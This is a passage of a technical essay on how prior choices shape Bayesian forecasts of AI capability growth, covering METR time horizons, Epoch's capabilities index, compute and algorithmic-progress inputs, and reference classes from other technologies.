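Climate scientists had this argument two decades earlier over climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In *Constraining climate forecasts* (2005), Frame, Booth and colleagues examined how estimates of it depend on the assumptions researchers make before using the observations. In *comment on frame et al* (2006), the climate scientist James Annan disagreed with parts of the paper but praised it for showing that apparently natural ways of describing initial ignorance can lead to markedly different results, especially when the evidence is weak.

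Climate sensitivity poses the same problem as doubling times, because it is inversely proportional to the climate feedback, the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Suppose observations put the feedback at 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre. The central estimate of sensitivity is then 3.7/1.2, or about 3.1°C. With a flat prior on the feedback, the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C is about 7%. With a flat prior on sensitivity from 0 to 20°C, the same observations give 34%, and lowering the upper limit to 10°C reduces that to 22%.

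The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used a flat prior on climate sensitivity in its Fourth Assessment Report. Nic Lewis, a critic of the flat prior, traces the paper that argued for it to a 2004 IPCC workshop. In *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, Lewis (2014) calls the paper influential and disputes its argument.

A flat prior for climate sensitivity from 0 to 20°C puts half its probability above 10°C. In *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one commenter asked whether people truly found values between 10 and 20°C plausible, and argued that if they didn't, the prior should give that range less probability than the range below 10°C. Another thought that basic knowledge of the greenhouse effect largely ruled out values above 10°C. Both commenters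 argued from what people already know instead of looking for a neutral prior.

### Why the average milestone date can be infinite

Very high climate sensitivities come from feedbacks near zero, and very late milestone dates come from growth rates near zero. If a milestone is D doublings away, the wait is D/g years, and its mean is

∫ (D/g) × p(g) dg

If the density p(g) stays above some positive value as g approaches zero, this integral diverges like the integral of 1/g, so the mean is infinite even if slow growth is improbable.

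A prior that is flat between 0 and 6 doublings a year implies a median wait of 10/3 = 3.3 years for a milestone 10 doublings away. The 90th percentile is 17 years, the 99th is 167 and the 99.9th is 1,667. A forecaster who simulates this prior and averages the waits will get a finite number, but each tenfold increase in the number of draws typically adds about 3.8 years to it, because a larger sample usually includes slower growth rates.

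Negative growth rates cause another problem. The loose prior from the six-system example has a mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so it gives a 7.7% chance of a shrinking horizon. The formula D/g then returns a negative wait, as if the milestone were in the past. On a straight-line trend, a shrinking horizon would never reach the milestone, and any chance of that makes the mean wait useless.

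Medians and other quantiles avoid both problems. Under the loose prior, the median wait for 10 doublings is 5.8 years and the 90th percentile is 58 years, while at the 95th percentile the 10 doublings never happen. Unlike means, quantiles also convert directly between quantities. The median doubling time is always 12 divided by the median growth rate, and the 10th percentile of one corresponds to the 90th percentile of the other. A forecast should therefore give the median date, a range of quantiles and the probability that the trend never reaches the milestone.

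A forecaster can make the mean finite by ruling out growth below, say, half a doubling a year. The mean then depends heavily on that limit, much as the climate estimate depended on the cap.

### A penalty in METR's curve fit

Some priors enter through software settings. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected on March 3, 2026 was one of these. METR had intended to choose the success curve, with steepness β, that made each AI system's results most probable. Instead, the code maximized

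C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The second term penalizes steep curves. A normal prior centred on zero contributes a term of the same form, −β²/(2s²), to the logarithm of the posterior. The penalized fit therefore gives the peak of a posterior with a normal prior on steepness, and the variance of that prior is proportional to C.

A steepness of zero would mean that task length has no effect on success, which nobody at METR believed. The prior was loose, but it made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong systems and shortened those of weak ones. When the curve uses log₂ of task length, lowering the steepness from 0.6 to 0.55 raises the 50% horizon of a strong system that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks from 12.7 hours to 15.9. For a weak system that succeeds on 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change reduces the horizon from 4.7 minutes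 to 3.8.

Since newer systems are stronger, the penalty made the trend steeper. When METR removed it, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, while earlier ones changed less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If that cut applied only to the newest system in the six-system example, the fitted slope would fall from 3.43 to 3.20 doublings a year, which would delay a milestone 10 doublings away by two to three months. The penalty is still in METR's code, but C is now 100,000. That makes the standard deviation of the implied prior 100 times larger, so the penalty has no practical effect.

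The mistake was to pull steepness towards zero. Pulling it towards the average for all systems might have been reasonable. METR tested this by hiding families of similar tasks and predicting the results on them, and the predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger. Using a single steepness for all systems gave the best predictions of the alternatives METR tried. Based on METR's figures, this version would give Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, compared with 12 under the corrected method.

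The shape of the curve is also an assumption. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. METR showed this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the shape of the curve.

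### The Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) states that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI systems.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists all the priors. Before conversion to the published scale, each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty have flat priors from −50 to 50, and the difficulties must sum to zero. The steepness of each benchmark's curve and the noise in its scores have log-normal priors, and the data determine how widely both vary between benchmarks. After the fit, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty. The calculation does not use release dates, so there is no explicit prior on the growth rate.

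The flat prior on capability implies a 91% chance that a system's expected score is below 1% or above 99% on a benchmark of average difficulty and typical steepness. The expected score falls between those extremes only if capability is between −4.6 and 4.6, which is 9% of the prior's range. This hardly matters for most systems, because Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and those scores pin down its capability.

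Perfect scores are harder to handle because the new method describes scores with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1 themselves. Epoch AI therefore changes a score of 100% to 99.9% before fitting. Less than two weeks after Epoch switched to this method, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that the results depend on the choice of 99.9%.

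Suppose a system gets a perfect score on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, the median in Epoch AI's prior. Two possible capabilities for the system would give expected scores of 95% and 99%. Raising the cutoff from 99.9% to 99.99% would make the perfect score favour the higher capability about nine times as strongly, even though the system's answers would be the same.

A perfect score does not provide that much information. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a system that gets 97% of such questions right still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to capabilities near that level and insensitive elsewhere. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, raising the expected score from 99% to 99.9% takes 11 ECI points, more than half the distance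 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The newest systems have the most near-perfect scores, so the cutoff can affect the end of the trend, where changes have the most influence on the slope.

*a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* extends the index by replacing its single capability with four skills and adding groups of people as test-takers. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have scores, which is too few for the fit to settle on one answer, so this version needs stronger priors. It adds two on ordering, including a fixed ranking of the human groups. These priors strongly influence the result, but readers can see them and disagree.

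### Simulating from the prior

Most people have no opinion about the standard deviation of a log-normal distribution, but they may well have one about how long AI systems' time horizons could be in three years. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) argues that analysts should judge a prior as part of the whole analysis, including its predictions. Prior predictive simulation is a practical way to do this. The forecaster draws a growth rate from the prior, calculates the horizons and milestone dates it implies, and repeats this thousands of times without using the measurements. If many of the results are unbelievable, the prior needs to change.

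Here are the results for the three flat priors on doubling times from 2 to 12 months, starting from a horizon of one hour. The milestone is again 10 doublings away, at 1,024 hours.

| Prior flat in | Median horizon after 3 years | 95th percentile after 3 years | Median years to milestone | 90% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 35 hours | 22,000 hours | 5.8 | 2.1 to 9.6 |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 160 hours | 90,000 hours | 4.1 | 1.8 to 9.1 |
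| Growth rate | 1,400 hours | 160,000 hours | 2.9 | 1.7 to 8.0 |

The median horizon after three years is less than a week of work under the first prior and about eight months under the third, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. A forecaster who finds one of these much more believable than the other already has an opinion about growth rates and can put it into the prior.

The second AI 2027 prior gives a 10% chance of a doubling time under half a month. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to nearly 17 million hours within a year, or more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Someone who expects AI systems to take over AI research might accept a 10% chance of growth that fast, but someone who chose the range just to be cautious probably would not, and could shorten the lower tail while keeping the median at three months.

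The simulation should also include the measurement process. For the ECI, that means simulating benchmark scores as well as capabilities, which would show that the flat prior puts most scores close to 0% or 100%. For time horizons, it means adding scatter and checking whether METR could plausibly measure series like the simulated ones.

Gelman and colleagues point out that a prior should logically come before the model of the data, although in practice analysts often choose it with that model in mind. They consider this reasonable because every statistical model is an approximation and the likelihood determines which parts of the prior matter. But checking what a prior predicts is different from adjusting it until it matches the measurements. If a forecaster centres a prior on 3.43 doublings a year because the six systems gave that slope, the calculation counts those systems twice and produces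 an interval that is too narrow.

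## Priors from compute, spending and algorithmic progress

To keep the capability measurements out of the prior, a forecaster can start from what goes into AI systems. Companies train each generation on more computation than the last, and researchers find ways to get more out of the same amount. Effective compute combines the two: it is the training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. (The AI Futures Model also uses it.) In doublings per year the two gains add up, so the growth rate of the time horizon is

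growth rate = conversion factor × (compute growth + algorithmic growth)

The conversion factor is the number of times the horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If effective compute doubles four times a year and the conversion factor is 0.5, the horizon doubles twice a year.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances of independent errors add. Suppose the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.30 for the conversion factor and 0.20 for the growth of effective compute. The standard deviation for the logarithm of the growth rate is then √(0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.36, and the 90% range extends a factor of exp(1.645 × 0.36) = 1.8 either side of the median. The conversion factor contributes most of this uncertainty, so halving its standard deviation would reduce the total to 0.25, while halving that of effective compute growth would reduce it only to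 0.32.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Training compute has the steadiest record. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows 5× a year, doubling every 5.2 months. In a summary of its findings, Epoch AI dates this trend from 2020 and gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. An older Epoch AI study recommended 4× to 5× a year as a baseline for future growth, before accounting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

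These figures describe single training runs. The world's total stock of AI chips has grown more slowly, by about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power added each quarter through sales of new chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. When additions grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and that seems to be happening. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity grew 2.6× over the year. The 4.6× in the title is the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which depends on more than raw computing speed, so forecasters need to check what a capacity figure measures.

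If the largest training run grows 5× a year while the stock of chips grows 2.6×, the run's share of the world's chips must nearly double every year, unless runs also get longer or use each chip better. At these rates, a run that uses 5% of all chips today would need all of them in under five years. The slower growth of the chip stock is therefore a good reason to doubt that 5× a year can last, though it is a poor guide to the size of next year's largest run.

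Spending lies between the two. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending growth at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing, including infrastructure, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Each dollar also buys more computation as chips improve, but part of the money pays for serving customers rather than for training.

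Algorithmic progress is the least certain input because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from how much less computation newer methods need to reach the same result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small AI systems with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs and training methods made it another 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

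The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a system learns to predict text. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large systems, and that much research on design made larger training runs possible rather than making small ones more efficient. An estimate based on time horizons includes later training stages and is 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9× to 37×.

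| Input | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× (4× to 6×) | 2.3 (2.0 to 2.6) |
| Total stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.7 |
| Total stock of AI chips, latest year | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 1.6 |
| Algorithms and data, small pretraining runs | 1.9× | 0.9 |
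| Algorithms, inferred from time horizons | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) | 1.8 (1.0 to 5.2) |

### A forecast tied to compute growth

The 3.5× figure comes from the most developed attempt to derive horizon growth from compute, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their theory has two equations. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is the algorithmic multiplier A times training compute C:

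Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps. The exponent β makes progress harder as A rises, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so algorithms must grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If algorithms improve faster than this, new ideas become harder to find and progress slows until it returns to that pace. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap closes within months.

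If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research compute, then

horizon growth = conversion factor × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. The paper's conversion factor is 0.454, and its quoted estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95. Multiplying 0.454 by 1 + λ/β, or 1.95, gives 0.89, so the horizon should double almost as often as compute does. In the paper's data for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, the two trends have nearly the same slope.

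This works only if the conversion factor is constant, which requires F to be a power law. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Their 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. When they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in log horizons. That rose to 95% when they adjusted for systems trained on an inefficient balance of size and data.

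They call the evidence limited. It comes from two model families, and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. The trend also levels off for the largest systems. A curve that allows the conversion factor to fall with scale explains 97% of the variation.

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth then stays at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute growth follows its historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation implies.

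Harder milestones are delayed more because they need more growth after the slowdown begins. If growth drops to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was due one year after the slowdown began takes three years instead, so it arrives two years late. One that was due after three years arrives six years late. Delays are longer still if the conversion factor also falls with scale, in which case a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

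Companies' 2026 buildout fits the early part of this projection. OpenAI's compute spending was still growing about 3× a year, and Anthropic's was growing faster, which a projection based only on OpenAI omits. The projected slowdown that causes the long delays is still two years away, so nothing built so far tests it.

The proportional rule has already underestimated growth, however. On METR's new suite, horizons have grown by 4.1 doublings a year since 2024, compared with 1.9 since 2019, and the compute figures show no similar jump. Epoch AI found that separate lines for reasoning systems and other systems best fit both METR's series and the ECI, with reasoning systems starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. A fourth index, based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The change seems to have come from how companies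 trained and ran their systems, particularly on tasks with checkable answers, so a conversion factor estimated on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 may be out of date.

### Counting the capability data twice

If a forecaster updates the conversion factor by dividing recent capability growth by recent growth in effective compute, the resulting prior contains the same measurements it will later be combined with. If inputs keep growing at the same rate, multiplying the factor by that rate gives the old fitted slope as the centre of the prior. Using that slope and its standard error as the prior for the same data leaves the posterior mean unchanged and makes the interval 29% too narrow.

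The double counting can also come from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues obtained their 3.5× by dividing METR's horizon growth by 0.454 and subtracting compute growth. Anyone who puts 3.5× back into the formula with the same numbers will recover METR's trend exactly, and may mistake this for confirmation. Their 0.454 is safer to use because it comes from the Llama and Qwen families, which are not the frontier systems that determine METR's trend line.

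Even with independent data, the conversion factor depends on which training counts as input. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a system predicts unseen text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the ECI frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who measures only pretraining would see almost no growth in inputs between the two systems and would need a very large conversion factor to explain o3's higher score.

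### Inputs that move together

The spread of 0.36 assumes independent errors. If the errors in the conversion factor and in effective compute have a correlation of 0.5, the spread rises to 0.44 and the 90% range extends by a factor of 2.05. A positive correlation could arise if an investment boom both sped up compute growth and paid for training methods that get more out of each doubling. The correlation is negative if the forecaster calculates the conversion factor by division, because overestimating past compute growth then makes the factor too small. At a correlation of −0.5, the spread is 0.26, but this apparent precision comes from reusing the capability data.

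Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, since researchers need compute to test ideas. Suppose compute grows by 2.3 doublings a year and algorithmic efficiency by 1.5. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress stays the same, growth in effective compute falls by 30%. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' theory, it falls by 50%. In a version of their theory where human researchers contribute separately, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45%.

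Spending, chip sales and training runs overlap even more, because companies spend money on chips and use the chips for training. The three series therefore largely measure the same investment boom. Averaging them as if they were independent would shrink the spread by a factor of √3 without adding much information.

### When past growth does not continue

Money is one limit on growth. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about $40 billion at an annual rate. If it grew 4× a year, it would reach $640 billion in two years and about $2.6 trillion in three. Revenue has kept up so far. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Revenue would have to keep growing at close to that pace to pay for further 4× growth in spending. Power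 and construction also limit growth. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI lists has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

AI systems that speed up research would push growth the other way. Two METR findings from November 2026 bear on this. The first uses data that OpenAI's chief scientist published in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's systems since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from the company. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict that the loss will fall more and more slowly under steady compute growth, because each doubling of compute lowers it by less than the one before.

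Multiplying the growth of effective compute by seven would be a mistake. The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was so small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If gw is right, much of the recent fall is catch-up that will not continue.

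There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of unseen code is small, and a change in how its systems split text into pieces may have distorted the comparison. The two-line fit uses at most 13 systems, so it is also a short series. The break in the loss trend does not appear in capability measures such as the ECI and METR's own index. METR has suggested that this could be because systems differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

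The second finding is more directly useful to a forecaster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

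METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. If so, algorithms must have sped up by more than the total. When compute growth stays the same and effective compute grows twice as fast, algorithmic growth has to rise by a factor of

2 + (compute growth / old algorithmic growth)

According to Epoch AI, the two have historically contributed comparable amounts, which makes this factor about three. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) puts it at 2.5 to 3 and estimates that researchers' work must have sped up roughly tenfold, because experiments still need compute and ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming in their theory that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress.

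The speed-up may simply reflect Anthropic gaining the benefit of reasoning systems a year after OpenAI did. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning systems appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. In that case, the speed-up would be specific to Anthropic, which fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers.

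Outsiders cannot easily settle this from the inputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The remaining public evidence is mainly a capability index, so a forecaster who puts METR's factor of 1.9 into a prior and then fits the same recent systems is again counting the data twice. The finding does show that such priors should be wide, since ryan_greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

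### An input-based prior in the six-system example

This example uses compute growth of 2.3 doublings a year, from the record of training runs, and algorithmic growth of 1.5, which lies between the small-scale estimate and the one from time horizons. Effective compute then doubles 3.8 times a year. With a conversion factor of 0.45, the time horizon grows by 0.45 × 3.8 = 1.71 doublings a year.

This estimate happens to equal METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. The agreement is weak evidence, because the figure of 1.5 for algorithms was a judgement. A figure of 0.9 would have given 1.44 doublings a year, and 1.8 would have given 1.85.

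The prior uses the spreads from the start of the section, with 0.30 for the conversion factor because reasoning systems may have changed that factor. The prior is log-normal because it is a product of uncertain positive quantities. Its median is 1.71 doublings a year, and its 90% range is 0.9 to 3.1, or from one doubling every 13 months to one every 4 months.

The posterior from a log-normal prior and a normal likelihood has no simple formula, so the forecaster multiplies the two at each growth rate on a fine grid and rescales the results to add up to one. The slope fitted to the six systems is 3.43, with a standard error of 0.60. The posterior mean is 2.85, about a third of the way from the fitted slope to the prior's centre, so the input-based prior has more weight than the loose prior (20%) but much less than the tight one (69%).

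Two variants show what happens if past growth does not continue. In the first, compute growth falls to 2.6×, the growth of the chip stock in the latest year, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, which cuts the prior median by 40%. In the second, AI speeds up progress by METR's all-developer factor of 1.4. Giving that factor a spread of 0.30 raises the total spread to 0.47. The six systems are invented, so this variant does not count any data twice. The milestone is still 10 doublings from the middle of the series.

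| Prior | Prior median and 90% range (doublings per year) | Posterior median | Years to milestone | 90% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.9) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 to 6.9 |
| Inputs continue | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.1) | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 to 5.1 |
| AI speeds up research | 2.4 (1.1 to 5.2) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 to 4.4 |

A forecaster who cannot choose among the three priors can give each a one-third chance. The data then change those chances, because a slope of 3.43 is much more likely under some priors than others. After updating on the six systems, the probabilities are 2% for the slowdown, 29% for continued growth and 69% for the speed-up. The combined forecast is 3.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.5 to 4.8.

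The 2% needs careful reading because the six systems show growth in the year they appeared, and the slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' projection would begin about two years later. Fast growth today is therefore very weak evidence against that slowdown. A forecaster who expects one should let the growth rate change between now and the milestone instead of lowering the prior for the current rate.

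## Priors from the history of other technologies

A forecaster can also collect the improvement rates of many technologies outside AI, called a reference class, and treat AI's rate as one more draw from the same distribution. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) states the underlying assumption that costs follow the same kind of process in every technology and differ only in its parameters, so any one technology is "drawn from an ensemble". Since the distribution includes no AI systems, this prior can't count the capability data twice.

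### How fast other technologies improved

Nagy and colleagues gathered yearly costs for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, in series of 10 to 39 years. They included every series they could find that used the same unit throughout and had at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. From each point in a series, they used the earlier data to forecast the later costs. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, gave the most accurate forecasts. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The size of the errors depended far more on the technology than on the law.

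Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from a similar collection of 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs fell by a statistically significant amount. They give rates of cost decline on a natural-log scale, so the halving time of a cost is 0.69 divided by its rate. A halving of cost counts here as a doubling of what a dollar buys.

Few technologies have long cost records, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate improvement rates in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. Magee and co-authors had already measured how fast 30 technologies improved over decades, and later work found that the best predictor of a technology's rate was how central its patents are in the network of patent citations. Singh and colleagues used this measure to predict rates for 1,757 fields that contain 97% of US patents.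 The predicted rates run from 1.9% a year for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for client-server network management, and most of the fastest fields are software.

| Technology | Rate (natural log, per year) | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of Farmer and Lafond's 53 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 9.9 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.14 | 6.9 years |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.72 | 17 months |
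| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.84 | 14 months |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 1.2 | 10 months |
| Fastest patent field (predicted) | 2.29 | 3.3 | 3.6 months |
| METR's time horizon since 2023 | 1.93 | 2.8 | 4.3 months |

The time horizon has grown 28 times as fast as the median technology improved and more than twice as fast as DNA sequencing. Only the patent predictions reach that speed, and only if the 228.8% is a continuous rate. If it is growth over a whole year, the predicted doubling time is 7 months, which is too slow. The predictions are also least reliable for software because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods.

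### What such a prior does to a forecast

The 53 rates fit a log-normal distribution fairly well, with a median of 0.10 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.86 in the natural logarithm. Under this prior, the probability of a slope at least as high as the 3.43 doublings a year in the six-system example is about 1 in 50,000.

This log-normal prior does not overwhelm the six data points. Its long upper tail falls only gently between two and four doublings a year, so the posterior in that range depends mostly on the data. The posterior mean is 2.65 doublings a year, and a milestone 10 doublings away takes 3.7 years, compared with 2.9 years under a flat prior.

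Suppose the forecaster instead uses a normal prior with the mean and standard deviation of the same 53 rates, 0.16 and 0.22 doublings a year. The prior then has 88% of the weight, the posterior mean is 0.55, and the milestone is 18 years away. The two priors are based on the same history but differ in how they extend it beyond the fastest technology on record. The history provides little evidence about how to do that, since only five of the 53 technologies improved faster than 0.12 doublings a year.

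The prior's median is no more reliable than its tail. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and their data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so the median mostly reflects chemical manufacturing in the decades before 1972. A forecaster who kept only the four kinds of computer and electronic hardware would get doubling times of 14 to 23 months instead of ten years.

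### Moore's law as a precedent

The most familiar member of that narrower class is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor halved every 17 months over 38 years of records. *The real cost of sequencing* explains the long exponential as a stack of S-curves, in which each innovation took off, levelled out and gave way to another. An exponential trend can therefore outlast the method that started it. This makes Moore's law a useful precedent for AI, where reasoning systems became the main source of gains after pretraining slowed.

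The same source points out that chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research and development. Some of the regularity may therefore come from companies working to a published schedule, which AI companies don't have in the same form. Moore's law is also a single case, famous because it lasted, so it shows that decades of steady exponential growth are possible but not how often they happen.

### Comparing prices with prices

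The table above compares a length of task with costs in dollars. AI also has prices, which allow a fairer comparison. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that, across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. In January 2025, an OpenAI system could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI overall has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as that of electricity. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The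 Epoch Brief*, gives the time periods these comparisons cover, and the ratios imply roughly the following halving times.

| Price | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 2021–2026 | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 13 months |
| Compute | 1940–2001 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 4.9 years |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 15 years |

On this evidence, AI is outside the class even when measured in dollars. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a somewhat slower fall of 5× to 10× a year, which still means halving every four or five months.

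But these studies track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, which is the fastest-moving price in the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index closer to the ones statistical agencies use for computers. It covers AI systems of all qualities on sale and adjusts their prices per token (a short piece of text) for capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 the index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). At that rate it halves every 16 months, almost exactly the rate for transistors. Half of the fall came in two months when important new systems arrived, and the index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

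The price figures also cover different periods. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance level falls 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter two years later. Five years of AI prices include many of these steep early declines because new performance levels keep appearing, whereas the electricity figure averages over eight decades of a maturing industry. One commenter on their article also asked how much of the decline comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. AI's rate of price decline therefore ranges from the fast end of the reference class to well beyond it, depending on which price one follows.

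### Changing the scale of the time horizon

Another explanation for the mismatch is that time horizon isn't the same kind of quantity as cost. A dollar spent on transistors could have bought the same amount of other goods as a dollar spent on milk, but a doubling of task length has no such fixed meaning. It might correspond to a small or large step in ability, depending on where on the scale it falls, as Nguyen and Fithian found.

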